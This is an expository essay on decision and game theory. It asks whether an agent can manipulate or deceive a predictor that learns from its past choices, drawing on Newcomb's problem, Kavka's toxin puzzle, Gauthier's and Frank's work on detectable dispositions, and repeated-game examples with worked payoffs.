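# Can an agent manipulate a predictor that learns from its past behaviour?

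## Newcomb's problem and predictors that learn

In decision theory and game theory, a predictor is a person or system that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses, or before the choice is revealed. Examples include a lender deciding on a loan and a card player who guesses that an opponent will bluff. Many predictors learn, in that their forecasts depend on the agent's record, the past choices they have seen it make. An agent who knows this can build a record that secures a favorable forecast and then do something else. Whether this works, and how much the agent gains, depends on the payoffs and on how the predictor makes its forecasts. Philosophers have mostly studied predictors through one thought experiment, Newcomb's problem.

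### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this but not what the predictor forecast.

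| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two schools of decision theory disagree about whether to take one box or both, as Paul Weirich explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it brings about. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so they two-box. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by the outcome one should expect on learning that one has performed it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time whichever choice the agent makes, a one-boxer can expect $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000, so evidential theorists one-box. Causal theorists respond to the complaint that one-boxers end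 up richer by saying that the problem is unusual and rewards irrational people.

In 1974, Nozick answered readers' letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would have taken one box and 37 both. Nozick defended the causal side, which favours taking both boxes, with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene for a fatal disease, and whoever inherits the gene also inherits a leaning toward scholarship. The son would rather be a scholar than a baseball player. Nozick thought it would be absurd for him to choose baseball because that choice would be good news about his genes, since it changes what he may believe about his father but not who his father was.

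In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice has no effect on the prediction that determined what is in the boxes. If the predictor learns from past behaviour, though, the choice does affect later predictions, and both causal and evidential decision theorists will count that effect when they weigh the choice. Whether an agent can manipulate the predictor is therefore a separate question from the dispute between the two theories, and it arises for agents who follow either one.

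### Where the forecast comes from

Writers on Newcomb's problem usually stipulate that the predictor is accurate without saying how it predicts. That is reasonable for the dispute between the schools, because they disagree even when the predictor's accuracy is only slightly better than chance. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that they disagree as soon as the agent rates the predictor's reliability above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the sure prize divided by the value of the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, put $10,000 in the closed box instead, which raises the threshold only to 0.55. A predictor with only a patchy record of the agent's past behaviour could exceed either threshold.

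Whether an agent can manipulate the predictor depends heavily on how the predictor makes its forecast, as some of Gardner's readers noticed. They wrote that their choice would depend on whether the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem. If so, they would try to decide on one box so that the predictor would detect that decision, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor, which he imagined as a being that measures the state of people's brains. The readers' plan might have worked against a cruder predictor.

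A forecast can draw on four kinds of evidence: what the agent says, its record, its inner state, or a simulation of it.

An agent can adjust its words more easily than the other evidence a predictor might use. It can announce that it will take one box without giving anything up, unless someone punishes broken promises or the agent minds breaking them. An announcement is therefore weak evidence for a predictor, since agents can make it equally easily whether or not they mean to keep their word.

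An agent can influence its record only by acting, and each time it acts it gives up whatever a better-paying act would have earned at that moment. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing costs $1,000 per round. This is small compared with a million dollars, so if the game were to continue, an agent might willingly give it up many times. An agent cannot change its past acts, so if its record is bad, it has to outweigh the old evidence with new evidence or find a predictor that has not seen the record.

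A predictor that measures inner states is harder to manipulate. The agent has to change its state before it is measured, and pretending to have an intention will fail if the predictor can tell it from a real one. An agent that sincerely intends to one-box when measured, and only later changes its mind, could still deceive a predictor that measures only present intentions. But the agent cannot plan to do this, because someone who already expects to take both boxes does not sincerely intend to take one, and Nozick's being would detect the expectation along with the intention.

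An agent has the least room to manipulate a predictor that works by simulation. Lewis regarded simulation as the model case of prediction, in which the predictor makes a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and sees what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or another person in the same position. If the agent would switch to taking both boxes at the last minute, a faithful replica switches too, and the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent can change the result by becoming a different sort of agent before the predictor copies it, but it will still be that sort of agent when it makes its own choice. Lewis also allowed for poor replicas, which an agent can exploit if it knows of a difference between itself and the replica that affects the choice.

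### Acts and dispositions

A learning predictor therefore relies on evidence that the agent can alter, at some loss to itself. The predictor also observes only the agent's acts, from which it has to infer a disposition, meaning the rule by which the agent would choose in each situation, including those it has not yet faced.

A borrower wants $3,000, which she can turn into $6,000, and she would owe the lender $4,000 at the end of the term. She gains $2,000 if she repays and keeps the whole $6,000 if she defaults. The lender will not risk that much on a stranger, but he makes loans a tenth the size on the same terms, and he lends more to people who have repaid ten of them. One borrower repays every loan she takes, while another repays every loan below $1,000 and defaults on anything larger. After ten small loans, the two have identical records. More small loans would not help the lender tell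 them apart, because their dispositions differ only on larger loans, which he has not yet made to either of them.

The second borrower earns $200 on each small loan and $6,000 on the large one, for a total of $8,000. If she had defaulted on the first small loan, she would have had $600 and no further credit. The honest borrower has $4,000 at the same point and can still borrow. If the lender keeps offering her the large loan, her total equals the second borrower's after her third large loan and exceeds it after her fourth.

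Both women may have repaid the small loans with the large one in view. Manipulation here means choosing what to say or do for its effect on later predictions rather than for its immediate payoff. By that definition, the honest borrower also manipulates the lender if she would otherwise have kept the money. Deception is manipulation that works by making the predictor's forecast false, and only the second borrower does this. The distinction matters because the predictor has no reason to resist manipulation that leaves him with a true forecast. For example, a lender who rewards good repayment records hopes that people will repay in order to earn one.

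Decision theorists also distinguish an act from the disposition to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal theorists can accept that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while maintaining that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit itself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. By committing, he means that the agent turns its future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding again. Such an agent manipulates the predictor without deceiving it, and collects $1,000,000. The readers who hoped to switch at the last minute wanted $1,001,000, so deception would have added 0.1% to what an honest commitment earns, whereas it triples the borrower's gain on the $3,000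 loan.

### What an open commitment is worth

To judge how much an agent gains from a predictor's mistakes, we need to know how much the agent could have earned without them, and game theory provides a standard for this. The table below shows the large loan as a game, with payoffs in thousands of dollars, the borrower's first and the lender's second.

| | Lender lends | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
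| Borrower repays | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Borrower defaults | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what one expects the other side to do. If the lender lends, the borrower's best response is to default, which gives her 6 instead of 2. The lender's best response depends on how likely he thinks she is to repay. If he puts that probability at *q*, his expected payoff is *q* − 3(1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 3, from lending and 0 from refusing, so his best response is to lend when *q* is above 3/4 and refuse when it is below. In a single transaction with a borrower who cares only about her own payoff, he foresees the default and refuses, and both get 0.

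If the borrower makes an open, binding commitment to repay before the lender decides, he lends and she gets 2. She can get more by committing to let a random device decide, which repays with probability 3/4 and defaults with probability 1/4. The lender then expects to break even. If he lends when he is indifferent (a slightly higher chance of repayment would remove the doubt), she gets 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3 on average. With any lower chance of repayment, he refuses. The most an agent can get by openly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, to which the other side best-responds is called its Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Here it is 3, or $3,000.

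The borrower can earn at most $3,000 per large loan on average against a lender who knows her strategy and acts in his own interest. If she earns more, his forecasts are wrong or he fails to act on them sensibly. An agent who gets less than its Stackelberg value might gain from manipulation that involves no deception, by making its real strategy credible.

Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's correspondents, argued that Newcomb's problem is equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and openly. If he was right, the agent is in effect making a commitment, and it does best by committing to take one box, which gets it $1,000,000. Choosing at random would not improve on this, because Nozick added a rule that the predictor leaves that box empty if it foresees a random choice. Against a predictor that doesn't follow this rule, an agent may profit from being partly unpredictable.

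### Three questions for any predictor

The manipulation works only if the agent's words or actions move the forecast in the direction the agent wants. If the plan involves deception, the agent must also remain free to act against the forecast afterward. For example, a borrower who has pledged her house as security may get an excellent repayment forecast but have nothing to gain by defaulting.

It is useful to compare the manipulating agent's total payoff with the Stackelberg value and with the total for an agent that takes the best immediate payoff every time. The manipulator's gain must be reduced by the payoff it gives up to build its record, and by whatever it loses once the predictor has added the deception to that record.

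A lender in the predictor's position can respond by disregarding promises, asking for security, or giving little weight to small repayments when he decides on a large loan. He can also refuse to lend more than $1,000 to anyone. That would protect him completely from the second borrower, but it would cost him $1,000 in interest each time the first one came back.

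## Announcing one choice and making another

An agent learns that it will face Newcomb's problem once, in a week. Before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent announces that it will take one box. The agent hopes the predictor will believe this and put the million in the opaque box, so that the agent can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

### What the announcement tells the predictor

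Suppose the predictor knows that half of all people are one-boxers and knows nothing about this agent except what it says. It fills the opaque box only if it considers one-boxing more likely than two-boxing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone who announces one-boxing is a one-boxer:

P(one-boxer | announces) = P(announces | one-boxer) × P(one-boxer) / P(announces)

If everybody announces one-boxing, whatever they mean to do, the predicted probability that any of them will one-box stays at (1 × 0.5)/1, or 50 percent. The predictor leaves the box empty for everyone. The two-boxers get $1,000 each, and the honest one-boxers get nothing, because the predictor cannot tell them from the liars.

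Now suppose that all one-boxers announce that they will one-box, but only a fifth of two-boxers do. Out of 100 people, 50 one-boxers and 10 two-boxers make the announcement, so an announcer has a 50/60, or 83 percent, chance of being sincere. The predictor fills the box for all 60, and the 10 who lied collect $1,001,000 each. The predictor can identify the other 40 two-boxers because only two-boxers make no announcement.

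The announcement multiplies the odds of one-boxing by five here, because one-boxers are five times as likely as two-boxers to make it. Whether that is enough for the predictor to fill the box depends on its prior odds. If only one person in ten were a one-boxer, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36 percent, and the box would stay empty.

The probability is also unlikely to stay at 83 percent. Each of the 40 quiet two-boxers could have gained a million dollars by announcing that they would take one box. Once they know that the predictor is listening, most of them will do so, and the probability will fall back toward 50 percent. If the predictor got its figure of one fifth from people who had nothing to gain from lying, it will misjudge anyone with a reason to lie.

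One-boxers and two-boxers want the same forecast, so a predictor can tell them apart by what they say only if insincere speakers lose more by saying it than sincere ones do. How much they must lose depends on when the loss comes. A two-boxer who hates lying feels the discomfort as she speaks, and to keep her quiet it would have to outweigh the $1,000,000 that a believed lie brings. A penalty for breaking her word can be much smaller. If she will lose a deposit of $1,001 by taking both boxes, then with the million in place she ends up with $999,999 from taking both and $1,000,000 from taking one. She now prefers to take one box, which makes her announcement true. But someone has to hold the deposit and check what she did. The predictor can check messages against later facts and rely on past acts, each of which required the agent to give something up, but only if the two meet repeatedly.

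### Intending to take one box, then changing one's mind

Some predictors read an agent's intentions and ignore its words. The agent might sincerely intend to take one box until such a predictor has finished its forecast, and then change its mind. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that shows why this is hard to do on purpose.

A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you intend to. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink it, and you are free to change your mind.

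If an agent plans to intend to drink, collect the money and then not drink, she expects at midnight not to drink, so she does not intend to. At most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend. She has no evidence that past winners were the people who drank, because she is the first to receive the offer. Repeating to herself that she will drink the toxin is not an intention either.

Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The million is a reason to intend to drink, but it is no reason to drink, because by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not. He compared intentions with beliefs, which depend on evidence much as intentions depend on reasons for the act. Most people could not make themselves believe that the earth is flat, even for a large reward.

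Philosophers still disagree about exactly why people can't intend to drink the toxin, and Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, compares their explanations. One is that only reasons for doing something can lead a person to intend it. That seems too strict, because people sometimes settle on a plan early just to stop thinking about the question. Another, which Rudy-Hiller attributes to Kavka, is that people cannot intend what they believe they will have no good reason to do. Alfred Mele gives a counterexample in which a curse makes a man named Ted drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can choose only whether to drink it intentionally, and his intentions persist unless he finds a reason to drop them. He will have no good reason to drink, but he can still form the intention and win the million.

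Mele himself thinks an agent cannot intend to do something it believes it will not even try to do. Rudy-Hiller thinks the agent believes this because it expects to have no motive that could explain the act. On either view, Ted succeeds because he knows he will drink, and an agent that is sure it will take both boxes cannot intend to take only one.

An unplanned change of mind is still possible. A woman may sincerely intend to take one box and realise only when she sees the boxes that she can get another $1,000 by taking both. If the predictor relied only on her intention, she leaves with $1,001,000. The forecast was false, but she did not manipulate the predictor, because she did not choose anything for its effect on the forecast. She would also find it hard to do this twice, because remembering her change of mind would make it harder to sincerely intend to take one box.

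### Binding oneself before the forecast

In Kavka's story, the victim's son suggests that she sign a contract giving everything she owns to the political party she likes least unless she drinks the toxin, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Either arrangement would give her a strong reason to drink, and she could then easily intend to. Kavka has the billionaire's contract forbid such arrangements, along with hypnosis, because they would work.

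Newcomb's problem has no such clause, and causal decision theorists would also bind themselves to taking one box before the forecast if they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects their theory, explains in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that binding oneself at that stage helps cause the million to be in the box. An agent that would otherwise take both boxes could pay almost $999,000 for a binding device and still come out ahead if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the agent could pay almost $979,000 and still come out ahead on average. Binding itself after the forecast would lose the agent the $1,000 in the other box and gain it nothing.

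Schwarz thinks that nobody can rationally decide to take one box once the boxes appear, but that a rational agent can still end up taking one box if it bound itself to do so earlier.

Most people have no way to bind themselves to taking one box and can only resolve to do so. Suppose that nine out of ten people who make this resolution keep it. A predictor that can detect the resolution, but not whether it will last, fills the box for all of them. Those who keep the resolution get $1,000,000 and those who break it get $1,001,000. The average is $1,000,100, slightly more than the $1,000,000 they would get by binding themselves. A predictor that can also tell whose resolution will fail leaves the box empty for those people, so they get $1,000 and the average falls to $900,100. Against this predictor, resolving is worth as much as binding only if the resolution is certain to hold.

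A causal decision theorist has a further difficulty because she knows that when the time comes, she will see no reason to leave $1,000 behind. She therefore expects to break her resolution and, if Kavka is right, cannot sincerely make it. Kavka allowed for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. If that pride is worth more than $1,000 to her, she will keep her resolution, but it then works as the deposit does, by changing what she stands to lose.

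David Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the best-known philosophers who think that a rational person can do without any of this. According to Rudy-Hiller, Gauthier holds that forming the intention to drink the toxin gives a person a reason to drink it. On this view, intending to drink and then not drinking was never feasible, so drinking is part of the best course of action open to her. If so, a resolution to take one box would be as good as a contract. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticised both men's answers. The difficulty with Gauthier's is that by the afternoon the woman has the money and can leave the vial alone. If she does, he has to say either that she is irrational or that she never had the intention.

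### Whether the choice must fit the earlier state of mind

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing with a related argument. They argue that a choice is rational only if it coheres with the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions, including those she had when the predictor examined her. Her psychological make-up causes both the forecast and the choice, so the two are not independent.

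They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight. A golfer with an injured shoulder might conclude that she should swing hard and stop as soon as she hits the ball. She will keep hitting bad shots, because people cannot swing properly while preparing to stop. In the same way, they argue, a player cannot make the right impression on the predictor while preparing to take both boxes.

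Viger and his colleagues also consider a player who convinces herself that she will take one box. When the time comes, she reasons that if she was convinced, the predictor must have been too, and takes both. They answer that this change of mind has its own telltale signs. Even if everyone played this way, the predictor would be right 99 percent of the time, and the opaque box would usually be empty. They agree that a friend who stands in for the player at the last minute should take both boxes, since the predictor never examined the friend.

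Their answer is correct for the predictor they stipulate, whose accuracy is no accident and does not depend on which strategies people happen to use. But the player's coherence alone would not make her predictable. She wanted as much money as possible all along, and taking both boxes once their contents are settled is consistent with that desire. To forecast her choice, a predictor needs to know both what she intends during the examination and how she will reason after it.

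Agents that bind themselves or make resolutions also need to know which predictor they will face. Schwarz illustrates this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon examines how people would choose in Newcomb's problem and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for those who would take both. Everyone then takes both boxes in front of the demon. Those who had committed themselves to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem get $1,000, and the committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think either predictor is more likely than the other. One of his readers replied that people constantly judge someone's character to decide whether to trust them, while such demons are rare. That seems true of ordinary life, but the reply makes the value of a disposition depend on what the predictors around the agent reward.

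### Dispositions that others can partly see

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier built a theory of morality on such judgements of character. His main case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis regarded as a Newcomb problem. Two people have agreed to cooperate, and each then decides, without seeing what the other does, whether to keep the agreement or defect. The table gives the first person's payoff and then the second's.

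| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other person does. Gauthier uses "straightforward maximizer" for someone who always chooses the act with the highest payoff, and "constrained maximizer" for someone who cooperates with people they expect to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

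Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out Gauthier's argument for the case where everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so it always gets a payoff of 1. A constrained maximizer gets 2 when it meets another constrained maximizer and 1 otherwise, so it does better on average if it has any chance of meeting one.

Gauthier recognised that people are not so transparent. He called them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty. The outcome then depends on how often people make mistakes. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer takes a straightforward one for its own kind and cooperates with it while the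 other defects. Everyone starts from the 1 that mutual defection pays. A constrained maximizer gains 1 whenever it cooperates with another and loses 1 whenever a partner exploits it, while a straightforward maximizer gains 2 from each such success:

Constrained: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

Straightforward: 1 + 2*rq*

The first is larger when *p*/*q* is greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. Constrained maximizers therefore need sharper judgement when there are fewer of them. If they make up half the population, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to fall for an impostor, and if they make up a fifth, more than six times as likely.

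Gauthier had claimed that a constrained maximizer does better if it has any chance of cooperating. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this claim by adding that the chance must be high enough to make up for the times others exploit the constrained maximizer. The article also says that, besides being able to detect dispositions, everyone must know how good everyone else is at detecting them, and know that the others know this too.

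Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a similar idea to explain why people in experiments cooperate when defecting would earn them more. A translucent player believes that if she switches from cooperating to defecting, the other player may notice and switch too. With the payoffs in the table, a player who is otherwise sure of her partner's cooperation gets 2 by cooperating. If her partner has a probability *a* of noticing the switch and defecting as well, defecting gets her 3 − 2*a* on average, so cooperating is better when *a* is above one half. The belief may be a habit from everyday life. It is mistaken in an anonymous experiment, where the partner can't see her, and a player who knew this could defect without being noticed.

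Critics have found gaps in Gauthier's argument even for people who are fully transparent. Mintoff points out that two constrained maximizers could each wait for the other and never start, because each cooperates only if they expect the other to. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. Richmond Campbell suggested avoiding this by looking for people who would cooperate if they moved second and had already seen the other person cooperate. Critics also object that a disposition may be worth having even though it leads to irrational acts, as causal decision theorists say about one-boxing.

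Several critics complained that Gauthier offered only two dispositions to choose from. Someone might prefer to look like a constrained maximizer and defect anyway.

### Imitators of honest signals

The economist Robert Frank made such people part of his theory. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts with blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but people known to blush have an advantage where trust is needed. Blushing is useful evidence because people cannot easily produce or suppress it at will. It therefore puts liars at a greater disadvantage than honest people, a condition that announcements of one-boxing failed to meet.

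If imitators could copy the honest signs perfectly and without effort, they would do better than honest people in every encounter and eventually replace them. If nobody could copy the signs, honest people would deal only with one another and the imitators would disappear. Frank's *Passions within Reason* (1988) covers the cases in between, in which people can tell an imitator from an honest person, but only with time or effort.

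Suppose a share *h* of the people playing the game in the table are honest cooperators, and the rest are imitators who always defect. An honest person can inspect possible partners to make sure of finding an honest one, but this lowers her payoff by *k*, to 2 − *k*. If she trusts everybody, she gets 2*h* on average. Inspecting is therefore better for her only when imitators make up more than *k*/2 of the population.

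When imitators make up less than *k*/2 of the population, nobody inspects. An imitator then gets 1 + 2*h*, which is 1 more than an honest person gets, so imitators become more common. Once their share exceeds *k*/2, honest people start to inspect, and imitators can deal only with one another, for a payoff of 1. As long as *k* is less than 1, honest people now do better and imitators decline. The share of imitators therefore settles at *k*/2. If inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.5, a quarter of the people who look honest are imitators, and if it lowers it by 0.1, a twentieth are.

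In this model, imitators survive whenever inspection costs something, because honest people stop checking once there are few enough frauds. A predictor that aims to make money rather than to be right every time would also stop checking at some point, because inspecting enough to eliminate the remaining imitators would cost it more than they do.

However, the model assumes that an honest person who rejects one partner can find another, whereas a predictor that deals with a single agent can only accept or refuse that agent. The predictor must also be able to observe the sign, and a lender who sees only a written application cannot see a blush.

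Frank's result also assumes that the cost of inspection is fixed, although imitators can raise it. An imitator who exploits a partner gets 3 instead of 1, and so has a reason to spend something on a better disguise. If disguises improve until inspection costs 1 or more, an honest person who inspects does no better than a defector who meets another defector, and honest people lose the advantage that would let them recover.

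## Repeated Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the record

A player who faces Newcomb's problem every week gives the predictor better evidence than an announcement or a blush would, because the predictor can look up what she took in earlier weeks. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, argued that repetition also changes what she should do. He started from Lewis's result that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and treated taking one box as cooperating. Game theorists advise defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma, but when two players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each can do better by cooperating as long as the other does. Schmidt-Petri concluded that a player should take both boxes if she faces the problem once, and one box if it will recur indefinitely. He thinks Nozick's story could describe either case, which would help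 explain why both answers attract people.

The player's payoffs are ordered like those in the prisoner's dilemma. She does best by taking both boxes when the opaque one is full and worst by taking only the opaque one when it is empty, just as a prisoner does best by defecting on a cooperator and worst by cooperating with a defector. The predictor is less like a prisoner, who always gains by defecting, because Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what the predictor gains by leaving the box empty. If it pays out its own money, it saves a million dollars. If it only wants to be right, it gains nothing by leaving the box empty for someone who takes one box. The player can ignore this difference, because in either case taking both boxes this week may mean an empty box next week.

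Causal decision theorists can therefore recommend taking one box here without conceding anything about the original problem. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends taking both boxes in realistic single-round cases. Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem exclude any motive to influence later predictions, which he thinks probably means that nobody may play twice.

Evidential decision theorists give the same advice for a different reason. A player who knows the predictor's rule and her own record can work out, before she chooses, how likely this week's box is to be full. Her choice therefore gives her no further evidence about it, and her only reason to leave the $1,000 behind comes from the later rounds.

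### What one lapse costs

The strictest predictor fills the opaque box every week until the player takes both boxes, and never fills it again. Let *d* be the probability, after each round, that there will be another. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now. In every later round she gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, a loss of $999,000. The expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), so she should go on taking one box if

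999,000 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1,000

This holds when *d* is at least 0.001, so honesty pays as well as taking both boxes even if the game has only one chance in a thousand of continuing. In general, the threshold is the amount in the clear box divided by the amount in the opaque one. With $900,000 in the clear box, *d* would have to be at least 0.9, which means an average of at least nine more rounds.

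A far more forgiving predictor can still deter her from taking both boxes. Suppose it bases its prediction only on her last choice. After taking both boxes, she can get it to predict one-boxing again by taking one box the next week, when that box is empty. She has gained $1,000 and then, if there is a next week, lost $1,000,000, so the threshold is again 0.001. If she took both boxes by accident, she would much prefer this predictor to the strict one.

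### Three ways to use the same record

Both of those predictors react to a single lapse. A predictor that uses more of the record needs a rule for weighing the exceptions. Suppose three predictors each use the last ten choices.

A majority predictor fills the opaque box if at least five of the player's last ten choices were one-boxing. A player who alternates between one box and two always has exactly five, so the box is always full. She gets $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 in turn, an average of $1,000,500 a round, while a player who always takes one box gets $1,000,000. No other pattern earns more in the long run, because she has to take one box at least half the time to keep the box full, and each empty box costs her $1,000,000.

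A proportional predictor fills the box with a probability equal to *q*, the share of the ten choices that were one-boxing. In the long run the player's average payoff is

1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)

Her average payoff per round is highest when *q* is 1, so she does best by always taking one box. Alternating earns her an average of only $500,500 per round. Each time she takes both boxes, she gains $1,000 but lowers the chance of a full box by ten percentage points in each of the next ten rounds, which costs her an expected $1,000,000.

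A pattern predictor uses the order of her choices as well as their number. It detects that she alternates, and fills the opaque box only when she is due to take one box. Her payoffs alternate between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so she again averages $500,500.

An agent that alternates against the majority predictor gains only 0.05 percent, because the clear box holds so little. If the clear box held $900,000, the agent would receive $1,000,000 and $1,900,000 in alternate rounds. The table gives the average payoff per round.

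| | Always taking one box | Alternating, $1,000 in the clear box | Alternating, $900,000 in the clear box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 | $1,450,000 |
| Proportional predictor | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $950,000 |
| Pattern predictor | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $950,000 |

The larger sum raises the gain against the majority predictor to 45 percent. Against the proportional predictor, the payoff becomes 900,000 + 100,000*q*, which is still highest at *q* = 1, but the player has much less reason to take only one box every time. Taking both boxes one time in ten now costs her an average of $10,000 a round, down from $99,900.

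A player can exploit the majority predictor because it has a cut-off. Once five of the ten choices are one-boxing, a sixth gains her nothing, whereas with the proportional predictor she benefits from every additional one-boxing choice.

The proportional predictor is more accurate than the majority predictor when players adapt to make more money. These players alternate against the majority predictor, which is then right half the time, but always take one box against the proportional predictor, which is then always right. The proportional predictor can be less accurate when players don't adapt. If someone takes one box 90 percent of the time whatever the predictor does, always forecasting one-boxing is right 90 percent of the time, while forecasting it at random in 90 percent of rounds is right only 82 percent of the time.

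### Choosing at random

A player can still profit from the pattern predictor by choosing at random. Suppose she draws lots each week and takes one box with probability 51 percent. The predictor has this exact figure but cannot foresee the draw, so it maximizes its accuracy by forecasting one-boxing every week. The box is then always full, and she takes the extra $1,000 in 49 percent of rounds, for an average of $1,000,490 per round.

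She gains $490 a round over an honest player, even though the predictor knows her disposition and expects to be wrong 49 percent of the time. She therefore manipulates the predictor without deceiving it. With $900,000 in the clear box, she would gain $441,000 a round in the same way. Her Stackelberg value against a predictor that aims only for accuracy is $1,000,500, if it forecasts one-boxing when the odds are even. Alternating earns exactly that from the majority predictor, so its failure to notice the pattern earns her no more than she could get by openly flipping a coin.

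Drawing lots is a bad plan against a predictor that sees only a short record. In ten draws at 51 percent, the agent has a 35 percent chance of taking one box fewer than five times. The majority predictor would leave the box empty in those cases, which would lower her average to about $648,000. She should alternate if the predictor counts her last ten choices, and draw lots if it knows her disposition. Either method goes badly wrong if she mistakes one predictor for the other.

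Nozick's rule against random choices would remove these profits, because the player who draws lots at 51 percent would always find the opaque box empty and would average $490 a round. Neal calls the restriction unmotivated because people often choose at random in games, and he thinks punishing a participant for it would be as odd as punishing one for using logarithms.

Random choices complicate what it means for the predictor to be reliable. In Neal's example, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can always tell the groups apart is right 80 percent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the predictor expects one-boxing and that the box is full. If the draw then comes out as two-boxing, she knows that the prediction was wrong, so the 80 percent figure, which was correct for her before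 the draw, no longer applies.

Nozick's rule would also be hard to apply for a predictor that has only a record. Ten choices made at random can look planned, and she could also deliberately imitate randomness, so the predictor would need to observe how she decides. Neal mentions an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor that expects her to take one box with probability *p* fills the box with the same probability. This is the proportional rule applied to her disposition. In a single round, evidential theorists would then set *p* to 1 and causal theorists would set it to 0. If the predictor learns *p* from her record and the game continues, causal theorists also have a reason to set it to 1.

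Whether a choice is random also depends on who is trying to predict it. Neal imagines a participant who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She does not know the answer until she works it out, but a predictor that can simulate her thoughts may already have the answer. Neal finds that she may do best to choose at random if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

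### A known last round

Schmidt-Petri's argument is about games that go on indefinitely, because a player has no reason to protect her record in a round that she knows is the last. Suppose there will be exactly 100 rounds. The strict predictor fills the box until she first takes both boxes, so she should take one box 99 times and both boxes in round 100. She ends up with $100,001,000, which is $1,000 more than she would get by taking one box every time.

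She does far worse if the predictor can reason about her as well as read her record. It predicts that she will take both boxes in round 100 whatever has happened before, so it leaves the opaque box empty. Her choice in round 99 then has no effect on round 100, so she takes both boxes in round 99 too, and the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to the first. She gets $1,000 in every round, for a total of $100,000.

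The argument works only if she and the predictor are both certain that she will take both boxes at the end. If the predictor thinks she may be someone who always takes one box, her early choices again affect what it believes, and she may have reason to take one box for most of the game. How long she has this reason depends on how the predictor updates on her record.

Predictors that follow a fixed rule do not take the end of the game into account, and some of them get far more than one forecast wrong. A player who has made ten honest choices can take both boxes six times before the majority predictor leaves the opaque box empty. With $900,000 in the clear box, taking both boxes in the last six rounds earns her $5.4 million more than honesty would.

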